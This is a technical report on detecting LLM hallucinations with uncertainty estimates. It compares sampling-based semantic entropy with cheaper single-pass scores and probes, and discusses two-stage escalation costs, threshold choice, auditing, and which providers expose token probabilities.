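Answer length can help detect hallucinations even with better labels. In the same study, when the prompt included five example answers, the length of a single Mistral answer had an average AUROC of 0.693 with the judge's labels, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy. One reason may be that the study counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a name or a date. An operator who counts refusals separately, or asks for answers of a fixed length, could lose most of this signal.

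Researchers can check for length bias by measuring how strongly a score correlates with length among equally correct answers. Gabriel and Wang did this for first-token confidence and found correlations between −0.02 and −0.04 on PopQA, but about −0.18 on TriviaQA for two of the three models. Length therefore explains little of their result. The result may also be biased because a Qwen model judged the answers of a smaller Qwen model. Santilli and colleagues prove that anything influencing both the labels and the scores can distort the AUROC, including a writing style shared by both models.

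### Weak sampling baselines

An estimator that uses little compute can also look good because researchers compared it with a poor version of sampling. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) kept semantic entropy but used a trained comparison function to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The average AUROC over 18 combinations of model and dataset rose from 0.610 to 0.726. This 0.116 gain is more than twice the gap between semantic entropy and the entropy probe on trivia. Some of the gain may reflect what the function learned in training, but the result shows how much the usual grouping step can lower semantic entropy's AUROC.

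The reported loss also depends on the prompt. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama 3.1 8B answered the same three sets of questions with and without five example answers in the prompt. Without the examples, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.760 for semantic entropy. With them, perplexity reached 0.784 and semantic entropy 0.773. The examples turned the loss from using one answer instead of several into a small gain, probably because they made the wording of answers more uniform. With Mistral, semantic entropy scored higher both with and without the examples.

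Results also change with the model. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, Ou and colleagues found that the whole-answer probability beat semantic entropy, 0.847 to 0.753. With Llama-3.2-1B, the whole-answer probability fell to 0.618, while EigV, one of the two sampling scores that did best overall, reached 0.815. Their overall ranking covers the four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters but not DeepSeek-V3, the one large model they tested.

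Two papers may report different figures for "semantic entropy" partly because they ran different code. Ciosek and colleagues, for example, followed Farquhar and colleagues' procedure but fixed bugs in the code that generates the test data. Comparisons are most reliable when both methods are run on the same answers and tuned with equal effort.

### Scoring different answers

Two methods may score different answers, since some evaluate a single answer and others, like Del and colleagues' combined score, evaluate the majority answer. When they do, a difference in AUROC is weak evidence of which system gives users fewer errors.

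A system with a lower AUROC can let fewer errors through. In a hypothetical example, a model's single answers are right 60% of the time and its majority answers 70% of the time. The score for single answers has an AUROC of 0.804, and the score for majority answers has 0.759. If both systems flag 10% of correct answers, the normal approximation gives 211 undetected errors per 1,000 questions with single answers and 184 with majority answers. Among the answers that reach users, 72% are correct with single answers and 77% with majority answers.

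### Too few test questions

With 1,000 questions, half of them answered wrongly, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.027 at 95% confidence. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, has only 164 problems, which gives a margin of about ±0.07.

Gabriel and Wang tested first-token confidence and agreement in meaning on the same 1,000 questions, which makes a difference easier to detect. They repeatedly resampled the questions and checked how often first-token confidence stayed ahead. Leads of 0.028 or more were statistically significant, and leads of 0.016 or less were not. A test of this size can miss a real loss of 0.01 or 0.02, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that an estimator using less compute performs as well. To support that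 claim, researchers would have to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and show that the whole confidence interval for the loss falls below it.

Splitting the results makes the samples even smaller. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared a trained detector with an outside judge separately for short and long outputs, a sensible way to rule out an effect of length. The detector had the higher AUROC in every group, but the group with the longest outputs had only 31 cases, with AUROCs of 0.865 ± 0.080 for the detector and 0.803 ± 0.106 for the judge. The comparison is therefore inconclusive for the outputs where length matters most.

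### Training and testing on similar questions

Sampling needs no training questions, but probes, heads and distilled students do, and researchers often test them on questions from the same source as the training questions. Tan and colleagues trained probes on one of two sets, trivia or school science, and tested them on both. For errors that vary between samples, the average AUROC was 0.91 on the training set's source and 0.89 on the other. For errors that the model repeats every time, it fell from 0.81 to 0.75. Other studies found losses of about 0.05 to 0.10 when the type of question or the length of the answer changed. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.759 lost another 0.05, it would catch about 31% of errors instead of 39%, under the same assumptions as before.

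An estimator may do well on familiar questions by learning which ones are hard. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) found that semantic entropy performed strongly on artificial arithmetic problems, but that a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question did almost exactly as well without running any model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 and clearly beat a difficulty measure, even though that measure used the number of steps in the reference solution.

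One study also tested a score based on how models did on similar past questions. Its AUROC was 0.908 on one dataset and 0.518, close to chance, on another. The researchers had predicted this drop because, on the artificial problems, the similarity measure captured little except difficulty. A probe can take the same shortcut by recognising types of question the model often gets wrong. Comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only the question's difficulty would reveal this, but few studies make that comparison.

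### Errors the model repeats

No score based on agreement can detect errors that the model makes every time. If 30% of a model's errors are of this kind, agreement can catch at most the other 70%, however many samples the operator draws.

Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same wrong meaning. They tested several scores on these errors and on errors that varied. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

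| Score | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average log-probability per token | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, familiar questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, unfamiliar questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes on two models, familiar questions | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Probes on two models, unfamiliar questions | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance on repeated errors because nearly all of them score zero, while some correct answers vary and score higher. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the sampled answers agreed, so the figure of 0.46 doesn't show how well sampling performs overall.

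Probes trained to predict correctness catch some repeated errors. Under the normal approximation, a probe with an AUROC of 0.81 catches about 48% of them while flagging 10% of correct answers, and one with an AUROC of 0.75 catches about 37% at the same 10% rate. But every wrong answer in these probes' training sets was a repeated error, so a probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse.

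Tan and colleagues passed each finished answer through a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. The second model helped because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

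Like repeated sampling, a student model trained only to predict agreement between samples misses repeated errors, because its training data labels them as certain. Adding correctness labels, as in EliCal, can reduce this problem.

The rate of confident errors depends on the model and the questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) looked at questions for which all of Qwen3-8B's sampled answers had the same meaning. Its figures imply that about 25% of these unanimous answers were wrong on TriviaQA and 44% on CSQA, so an operator who showed users only unanimous answers would still show them many wrong ones. A score computed from the logits separated right from wrong among the unanimous answers with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.67, so the logits contained some information about correctness that agreement between samples did not.

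Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when other tests show that they know the correct one. In *HACK* (2025), 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. These figures exclude errors that come from ignorance, so they don't give the share of all errors that are confident.

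Tan and colleagues also compared models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the total. If this continues in stronger models, sampling will detect a smaller share of their errors, and an estimator that uses less compute could match sampling simply because both miss the same errors.

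### Large models, long answers and agents

Most comparisons of cheap estimators with sampling use open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, published in November 2026, still tested Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B, which date from 2023. Ou and colleagues tested a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and Kang and colleagues tested a commercial one, GPT-4o-mini, but both date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best current models. On trivia, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy with GPT-4o-mini (0.836 versus 0.813) but a lower one with Llama 3 8B (0.759 versus 0.799). That fits the idea that stronger models are better at stating their confidence, but two models are too few to establish it.

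There is less evidence on long answers, and it is less encouraging. When Kang and colleagues moved from trivia to biographies with Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.799 to 0.682. LARS, a trained scorer that uses token probabilities, fell from 0.861 to 0.677, slightly below semantic entropy. At an AUROC of 0.68, a method catches only about 27% of errors while flagging 10% of correct content. Obeso and colleagues' probes did much better on long text, but they were trained on it and targeted only invented entities.

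Tests can check programming answers exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the whole-answer log-probability was among the better scores for code. On HumanEval with Qwen3-4B, Ou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.64 for P(True) and 0.47 for semantic entropy, each with an error of 0.04 to 0.05. Semantic entropy probably did badly because an entailment model that compares sentences can't tell whether two programs do the same thing. A score that takes less compute and beats semantic entropy on code may therefore not beat a sampling method suited to code.

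A detector's performance on single answers can be a poor guide to its performance on agents. Suppose an agent takes forty steps and a detector flags 10% of correct steps. If the flags are independent, 98.5% of runs without any mistake will have at least one false alarm. To keep false alarms to 10% of such runs, the detector can flag only about 0.26% of correct steps. Under the normal approximation, a detector with an AUROC of 0.804 would then catch about 6% of wrong steps, and one with an AUROC of 0.759 about 4%. These figures are rough, because mistakes in real runs are not independent and a wrong step may cause visible problems later. But an operator who wants to check every step needs a detector that performs well at very low false-alarm rates, and AUROC is a poor measure of that because it averages over all thresholds.

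## Sampling only the doubtful queries

An operator can combine a single-pass estimator with repeated sampling in a two-stage system. The first stage estimates the uncertainty of every answer from the one generation the user receives. The second stage samples extra answers only when that estimate is above a threshold.

If each extra answer costs about as much as the first, the expected cost per query is

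1 + fN

where f is the share of queries that the system escalates to the second stage and N is the number of extra answers. Escalating a fifth of queries with N = 10 gives 3, compared with 11 for sampling every query. For the ordinary chat query, where an extra answer adds only 60%, the multiplier falls from 7.0 to 2.2. If long answers tend to look more doubtful, f should be the escalated queries' share of spending, which will be higher than their share of queries.

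The same reasoning applies to longer chains of detectors. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) multiplies each detector's compute by the share of queries that reach it. Its first detector settled 57.4% of queries, and the whole chain used about 72% as much compute as running every detector on every query.

### What the first stage misses

The second stage can only catch errors that reach it. If the escalated queries contain a share e of all errors and sampling catches a share s of those, the system catches e × s. When the escalated fifth of queries holds half of all errors and sampling catches 80% of them, the system catches 40%. Drawing a hundred samples instead of ten could not raise the total above 50%, because the first stage scored the other half of the errors as confident and sent them straight to the user.

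Under the normal approximation used earlier, the first stage needs an AUROC of about 0.75 for the most doubtful fifth of queries to contain half of the errors if 10% of answers are wrong, and about 0.85 if 30% are.

Sampling the doubtful queries also catches fewer errors than flagging all of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 50 of those are among the 200 doubtful ones. Flagging all 200 catches 50 errors and raises 150 false alarms. If sampling catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 10% of the correct ones, it catches 40 errors and raises 15 false alarms. The second stage is therefore worth running only if avoiding false alarms is important. Sampling all 1,000 queries would catch 80 errors and raise 90 false alarms, but would use nearly four times as much compute.

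These figures assume that sampling works as well on escalated queries as on others, which is optimistic if the first-stage and sampling scores are correlated. If they are, a correct answer with a doubtful first-stage score will probably also vary between samples, so sampling will identify fewer of the wrongly escalated answers as correct.

Correlation also limits the gain from adding two scores. If two equally good scores have a correlation of ρ within the right answers and within the wrong ones, the gap between right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, is √(2 / (1 + ρ)) times as large for their sum as for either score alone. Two scores with AUROCs of 0.80 would reach 0.88 together if they were independent, but only 0.82 if their correlation were 0.67.

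Gabriel and Wang measured an average correlation of 0.67 between first-token confidence and agreement among ten samples, which fits the small gain of 0.021 they got from combining the two. (Their correlation includes the part that comes from both scores tracking correctness, so the close match with the formula is partly luck.)

### Testing escalation signals

Pishehvar and colleagues made the most careful study of what should trigger escalation. A small model first answered each question ten times, and if the answers disagreed, the question went to a larger model rather than being sampled more. Their main test used 250 GSM8K problems and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters.

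They scored each signal against three targets: whether the small model was wrong, whether escalating would help (the small model was wrong and the large one right), and whether the large model was wrong. The table gives AUROCs.

| Signal | Small model wrong | Escalating would help | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
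| Both combined | 0.852 | 0.749 | 0.608 |
| Difficulty | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |
| Calibrated difficulty | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.535 |

The two difficulty rows are controls. The first ranks problems by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution. This ranking works poorly for the second target because escalation helps most on problems of medium difficulty. The small model can solve the easy ones, and both models fail on the hardest. The calibrated control ranks each problem by how often the target was true for other problems of similar difficulty. A signal that can't beat the better of the two controls measures only question difficulty.

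The paper, subtitled "Five Ways to Fool Yourself", lists five mistakes to avoid in its discussion. One is reporting an AUROC without naming the target, since the same entropy scores on the same problems gave 0.871 or 0.734 depending on the target. Another is leaving out the difficulty control. Adding that control had undone the authors' earlier result on artificial arithmetic.

Testing a signal where escalation can improve little is also a mistake. Even a perfect router can beat always using the large model only on questions that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. Those made up 8.8% of the GSM8K problems and 2.1% of the arithmetic ones. A small preliminary check of PopQA's questions about obscure subjects found none, and both models were wrong 72% of the time. Those questions need a document search because neither model knows the answer.

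Results from one dataset also may not generalise. The average negative log-probability had an AUROC of 0.857 in a pilot with 15 arithmetic problems, about 0.43 on a set of 96, and 0.647 on GSM8K. Resampling the answers to the same 96 problems raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.830 to 0.867, so differences below about 0.04 are disregarded.

The remaining mistake is to hide the cost of sampling. If the small model answers k times, the system escalates a share r of queries, and a large-model answer costs γ times as much as a small-model one, routing costs k + rγ per query. Always using the large model costs γ, so routing is cheaper only when

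γ > k / (1 − r)

Escalating 56% of GSM8K problems gave the highest accuracy, 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random and 48.4% for always using the large model. But with k = 10, routing saves money only if the large model costs at least 23 times as much as the small one. Estimated from parameter counts, the ratio was about 12, which made routing 39% more expensive than sending every problem to the large model.

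Taking fewer samples fixed this. In a rerun, five samples detected the small model's errors as well as ten, with AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.862, while three reached only 0.791. With five samples and the combined score, escalating 40% of problems gave 50.8% accuracy and cost 18% less than using the large model alone.

The condition is harder to meet with current commercial models. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, so an operator that escalates a fifth of queries from Sol to Astra can sample at most three Sol answers per query if routing is to cost less than always using Astra. If the score came from a single answer, routing would cost 1.8 times as much as one Sol answer, compared with four times as much for always using Astra.

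To avoid repeated sampling, Pishehvar and colleagues also tried looking up how the models had done on the most similar of 150 stored problems. This cut the cost to 57% of always using the large model, but the AUROC for predicting the small model's errors was only 0.607. In a separate test on artificial arithmetic problems, adding a probe on hidden states to semantic entropy raised the AUROC for predicting whether escalating would help from 0.733 to 0.895. That combination still needs the repeated samples, and it led to only one more correct answer across the 26 test questions after routing.

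The GSM8K result held up on a second sample of 150 problems, with an AUROC of 0.863. Still, the model's accuracy of 48.4% is far below what a 12-billion-parameter model usually scores on grade-school maths. The study capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have cut off some of the working. If so, part of semantic entropy's success may come from detecting unfinished solutions.

### Savings in other studies

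*Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the two-stage design. A small network estimates whether an answer is right from one finished reasoning trace, including how the probability of each multiple-choice option changed from sentence to sentence. The model samples more solutions, up to ten, only for doubtful questions, and stops early once the solutions agree. On average, this used 71.7% fewer tokens than always sampling ten solutions, and accuracy fell by 0.41 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

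Part of that saving comes from stopping early. Compared with a system that stops early but samples on every question, the reduction was 36.6%. The token counts exclude the compute used to calculate the option probabilities after each sentence. The study measured how often the final answers were right, so it doesn't show how well the system would warn users about wrong ones.

Savings are smaller when an operator wants to keep nearly all the benefit of the second stage. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared ten answers from one model with ten from a second model, but only when agreement among the first model's answers was intermediate. Checking every question this way raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Keeping 95% of that gain required checking 72% to 86.5% of questions, depending on the dataset, while keeping 70% required checking 39.5% to 48.5%.

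In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) asked several different small models the same question and called a 70-billion-parameter model when the small models disagreed. The system used 40% of the large model's compute and roughly matched the large model's quality on translation, summaries and questions about a passage. On trivia it scored 0.750, compared with 0.807 for the large model and 0.776 when one small model's token probabilities were used instead of agreement.

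*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) reports a 31% cost saving on 75,000 real search queries from a photo-management system. A model with 4 billion parameters extracted details such as the camera and lens, and doubtful queries went to a model with 12 billion. But the cost formula counts only the large model for an escalated query, although the small one has to answer first to produce the score used to decide whether to escalate. The reported cost implies that about 53% of queries were escalated, and counting both models for those cuts the saving to about 13%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was also slightly lower than with the large model alone (0.91 instead of 0.932).

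Searching for documents only when the model is uncertain can improve answers as well as reduce the number of searches. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 63.6% without searching and 61.0% with a search for every question, presumably because some retrieved passages were misleading. Searching only when the answer contained a very uncertain token gave 65.0% accuracy with searches on 22% of questions. That is only seven more correct answers than without searching, but the rule clearly avoided most searches without losing accuracy. On SQuAD, where the model alone answered 17.6% of questions correctly, the same rule searched for nearly every question and so avoided almost no searches.

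### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let L be the cost of a missed error, A the cost of a false alarm, and S the cost of the extra answers. Sampling catches a share s of wrong answers and flags a share q of correct ones. If the first stage gives an answer a probability p of being wrong, accepting it has an expected cost of pL, while sampling costs

S + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)qA

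Sampling is cheaper than accepting the answer when

p > (S + qA) / (sL + qA)

The operator can also flag the answer without sampling, which costs (1 − p)A on average. Sampling is cheaper than that when

p < ((1 − q)A − S) / ((1 − q)A + (1 − s)L)

The system should therefore accept confident answers, flag very doubtful ones at once, and sample only those in between.

Suppose a missed error costs $5 and a false alarm costs $1 of someone's time. Ten extra answers to the ordinary chat query cost 12 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, and s and q are still 0.8 and 0.1. The thresholds are then 5% and 41%. Without sampling, the operator should flag any answer with more than a 17% chance of being wrong.

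In a set of 1,000 queries, 600 might have a 2% chance of a wrong answer, 200 a 10% chance, 120 a 25% chance and 80 a 60% chance. The expected number of errors would then be 110.

| Policy | Queries sampled | Errors missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 110 | 0 | $550 |
| Sample every query | 1,000 | 22 | 89 | $319 |
| Flag above 17%, never sample | 0 | 32 | 122 | $282 |
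| Sample everything above 5% | 400 | 32 | 30 | $236 |
| Sample from 5% to 41%, flag above 41% | 320 | 22 | 59 | $207 |

Using two thresholds misses no more errors than sampling every query and takes about a third of the samples. Sampling every query takes more compute here than using the first-stage score alone.

For the reasoning query, ten extra answers cost $2, but the false alarm they might prevent costs only $1. Full sampling is therefore never the cheapest choice, and the operator should either flag the answer or draw one or two more.

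When the second stage is a stronger model, the system can likewise decline the most doubtful queries instead of escalating them. Small and large models often fail on the same questions, so escalating those wastes money. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors, compute and refusals. Letting the smaller models decline reduced cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, while refusals rose by 4.1%.

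All of these rules need p to be a real probability, so the operator has to calibrate the first-stage score on labelled queries. Kotte used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the observed error rates, and cut the average calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03. Kotte credits calibration for the savings. Calibration helps the operator decide where to put the threshold, but a rising curve doesn't change which queries look most doubtful.

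A rising curve is also the wrong choice if the score is higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones. *HalluScan* (2026) found that semantic entropy was slightly higher for correct answers in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, because the models kept repeating common misconceptions.

A threshold chosen for one kind of query rarely works well for another. For each dataset, Xiong and colleagues chose the threshold that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within half a point of the best. With one model, this threshold, the minimum probability of being right, ranged from 0.20 on maths problems to 0.80 on general exam questions.

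### Auditing the answers that pass

New kinds of queries, a model update or a changed prompt can make the first stage worse, and this can go unnoticed because the system never samples the answers it accepts. Tracking the share of queries escalated takes no extra compute, but that share can stay the same even when the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

The operator can detect this problem by running full sampling on a small random share of the accepted queries and recording how often the samples disagree enough to raise a flag. If the system escalates a fifth of queries and samples ten extra answers for each, auditing 1% of the rest in the same way raises total compute only from 3 to 3.08 times that of answering every query once.

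Suppose a service receives 10,000 queries a day and escalates 2,000 of them to sampling, which flags 600 (30%). The service also audits 80 of the 8,000 accepted queries each day, and over time sampling flags 4% of those audited. At that rate, sampling would flag about 320 of all the accepted queries, so the two-stage system raises about 65% of the flags that sampling every query would raise. If the audit rate of flags doubles to 8%, that share falls to 48%. The operator can calculate this share without knowing any correct answers.

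Such a change takes time to detect. One day's 80 audits would produce about three flags at the old rate and six at the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Over a week, the expected numbers are 22 and 45, with a standard deviation of about 5 at the old rate, so the change would be clear. The hospital department accepts only forty of its fifty daily queries, so even if it audited one in ten of those, it would need twenty weeks to collect as many audits as the larger service does in a week.

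The operator must choose the audited queries at random. Auditing only answers just below the threshold will miss a new kind of query that the first stage scores as very safe. The extra samples can also help train a distilled first stage, provided the operator weights each audited query to represent the many that were not audited. But sampling can't reveal errors that the model repeats every time, so someone should check a few of the audited answers against a reliable source.

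## What providers and operators run

Which estimators someone can use depends largely on who runs the model. A lab that serves its own model can read everything the model computes. An operator that downloads and runs an open-weight model can too, but has to pay for the hardware and adapt the serving software. A customer of a closed model receives text and sometimes token probabilities. A company that rents an open-weight model through someone else's interface usually has the same limited access.

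| What the score reads | Examples | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Self-consistency, discrete semantic entropy, stated confidence | Everyone |
| Token probabilities | Whole-answer log-probability, first-token confidence, P(True) | Labs, open-weight operators, some customers of closed models |
| Logits, hidden states or attention weights | Logit Magnitude, RAUQ, probes, uncertainty heads | Labs and open-weight operators |

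Customers who receive only a model's text output can use full sampling, which takes the most compute, but few of its substitutes.

### Token probabilities from closed models

OpenAI has not provided token log-probabilities (logprobs) for any reasoning model since o1-preview, its first, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message for such requests: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

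Some later models do return probabilities when the customer turns reasoning off. One developer in that thread got them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4, but requests to the last three failed if they specified more than one candidate per token. GPT-5.4 later returned twenty candidates, while requests to GPT-5.4-mini still failed. The developer who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted a cheap confidence signal for classification labels, but both models returned an empty list of probabilities whenever the request required a fixed output format, which most people would use for a classifier. These reports come from users rather than official documentation, and predate the GPT-6 models.

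The whole-answer log-probability needs only the probability of each chosen token, but first-token confidence uses the entropy of the candidates, so the number of candidates matters. Gabriel and Wang used 100 candidates, but 20 would usually be enough. In the earlier example, where two models were asked for the capital of Australia, dividing by ln 20 instead of ln 100 lowers the scores from 0.93 and 0.72 to 0.89 and 0.57 but doesn't change their order.

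One developer on a forum also suspects that OpenAI altered the probabilities it returned to mask those of tokens drawn from outside the top twenty. If so, the score would be least accurate at the most surprising tokens, which are often the ones that matter.

An operator whose users need reasoned answers could request a second answer with reasoning off to read its probabilities. For the earlier query with 5,000 tokens of output, a 300-token second answer adds about 10% to the cost, even if the prompt is billed again at full price. But the resulting score would apply to the answer the model gives without reasoning. It might flag a hard sum that the model gets right when it reasons, and it can't reveal a mistake made during the reasoning.

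Google extended access to token probabilities and then appears to have narrowed it. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, could see the probability of each token a Gemini model chose and of its main alternatives. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests for probabilities from the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had worked until that day, then began to fail with a message that the models did not support the feature. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that neither of those models returned probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Google's newer Interactions interface also lacks the settings for requesting them, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions"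 API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

An operator who had tuned a threshold on Gemini 3 Pro's probabilities would have had to replace the method at once, not just recalibrate it. Anyone who relies on a closed model's token probabilities should keep a fallback score that can be computed from the text alone.

Anthropic lets customers reach Claude through software written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the settings for token probabilities as ignored and limits each request to exactly one answer. For several other missing features, such as prompt caching and guaranteed output formats, Anthropic directs customers to its native interface. It doesn't do this for token probabilities, which suggests the native interface doesn't return them either.

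Anthropic's compatibility layer for OpenAI programs ignores most unsupported settings without returning an error. A program moved from OpenAI to Claude would therefore get normal answers but no probabilities. The layer also lowers any temperature above 1 to 1, so a threshold tuned on samples drawn at 1.2 would no longer fit. Because the layer doesn't support caching, generating ten extra answers raises the total cost to 11 times that of a single answer, even when the prompt includes a long document. With caching at Anthropic's native prices, the total for a long document would be between 1.8 and 2.5 times the cost of a single answer.

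Customers may have limited control over temperature at OpenAI too. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer wasn't sure whether models from GPT-5.1 onward applied the requested temperature or accepted the setting but ignored it. An operator can test this by asking a question that has many acceptable answers several times at a low temperature and several times at a high one, then checking whether the answers vary more at the high temperature.

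Google's standard interface allows up to eight answers per request for Gemini 2.0 and later models, but customers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models have to send a separate request for each answer. Del and colleagues' combined score with one extra answer suits these customers best. They can also pass the finished answer to an open model that has a probe, with the loss of accuracy described earlier.

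### Certainty scores for open models

IBM publishes a low-rank adapter, like EliCal's, that lets its open-weight Granite models return a certainty score. After the model has answered, the operator switches the adapter on and the model writes the score as a percentage. According to IBM's *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct*, the score runs from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points and takes about three tokens. The adapter can also score a question before the model answers it, in which case the operator then deletes the score from the conversation and has the model answer without the adapter.

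Generating three tokens takes little compute, but with an ordinary adapter the server has to process the whole conversation again. IBM's *rag-intrinsics-lib* therefore includes a second type, an activated adapter, which affects only the tokens after the operator switches it on, so it can reuse the cached conversation. If the instruction that triggers the score takes ten tokens, scoring the ordinary chat answer adds about 53% to the compute with an ordinary adapter and 1% with an activated one. The adapters also take little storage. The folder with both types is 177 MB, compared with about 16 GB for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

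The model card for an earlier version, IBM's *Granite 3.0 8B Instruct*, limits the add-on to answers from its own base model, because certainty depends on what a particular model has learned. IBM calibrated that version on questions about documents, but the score estimates only whether the answer is correct. A correct answer that the model learned in training can get a high score even if it isn't in the documents. A law firm that needs a supplied contract to support every statement would need a separate check.

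IBM also warns that the scores should do well on realistic questions in aggregate but may be surprising for individual answers, particularly when a question is designed to mislead the model. The highest possible score is 95%, so an operator can't set a threshold that accepts only answers with less than a 2% chance of being wrong. IBM presented a combined add-on for the same model, which also detects hallucinations, as an experiment still under development.

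Operators can compare several methods using open-source Python packages such as LM-Polygraph and UQLM, which implement many of the published scores. Running two scores from one package on the same answers avoids the differences in code that make published figures hard to compare. Even with these packages, a score based on token probabilities requires a model that returns them.

### Probes on Gemini's traffic

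OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have disclosed that they run uncertainty estimates on every answer they serve. They may do this privately, but a lab's research papers on a method are not evidence that its products use it. The closest documented deployments screen for misuse rather than wrong answers, but they indicate what scoring live traffic requires.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind work behind the probes that now run on user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes in the paper read the model's hidden states as it processes a prompt and estimate whether the user wants help with a cyber attack. Having a second model of similar ability check every interaction could double the cost of the service. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language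 model prompted to do the same job.

Error was measured as a weighted average of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as misses. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores reduced the error below that of either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

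Because running costs are so low, most of the expense is in training and upkeep. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a probe trained on short prompts can fail on long ones, but training on long prompts takes a lot of memory. The hidden states from one layer of even a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, would take about 8 GB for a million-token prompt, so fewer than ten such prompts would fit on an 80 GB H100. Kramár and colleagues had to keep moving data in and out of the chips' memory, which raised the cost of training 22-fold.

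Changing how the probe combines its token scores gave most of the benefit of training on long prompts. A simple linear probe averages over the whole prompt, which dilutes a signal that comes from only a few tokens. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Trained only on short prompts, it had an error of 2.64%, close to the 2.38% of a probe trained on long ones. Averaging over a long report would also dilute the signal from one wrong date, so the design may be useful for uncertainty estimation too.

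The random starting point of training also affected the results. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This lowered the error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the choice of design mattered more, with a typical error of 6.4% for the averaging linear probe and 2.5% for the best design. Google also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test programs, and one of the designs it found did about as well as the best handmade ones. An operator with a small team could therefore automate part of the work, but would still need labelled examples of each new kind of traffic. In this study, cybersecurity specialists curated and labelled several of the datasets.

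Production also requires much lower false-alarm rates than most uncertainty research uses. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. At that rate, a service with 2.5 billion prompts a day, as ChatGPT had in July 2025, would produce 17.5 million false flags a day. If 90% of its answers were correct, an uncertainty score that flagged 10% of correct answers would put false warnings on 225 million answers a day.

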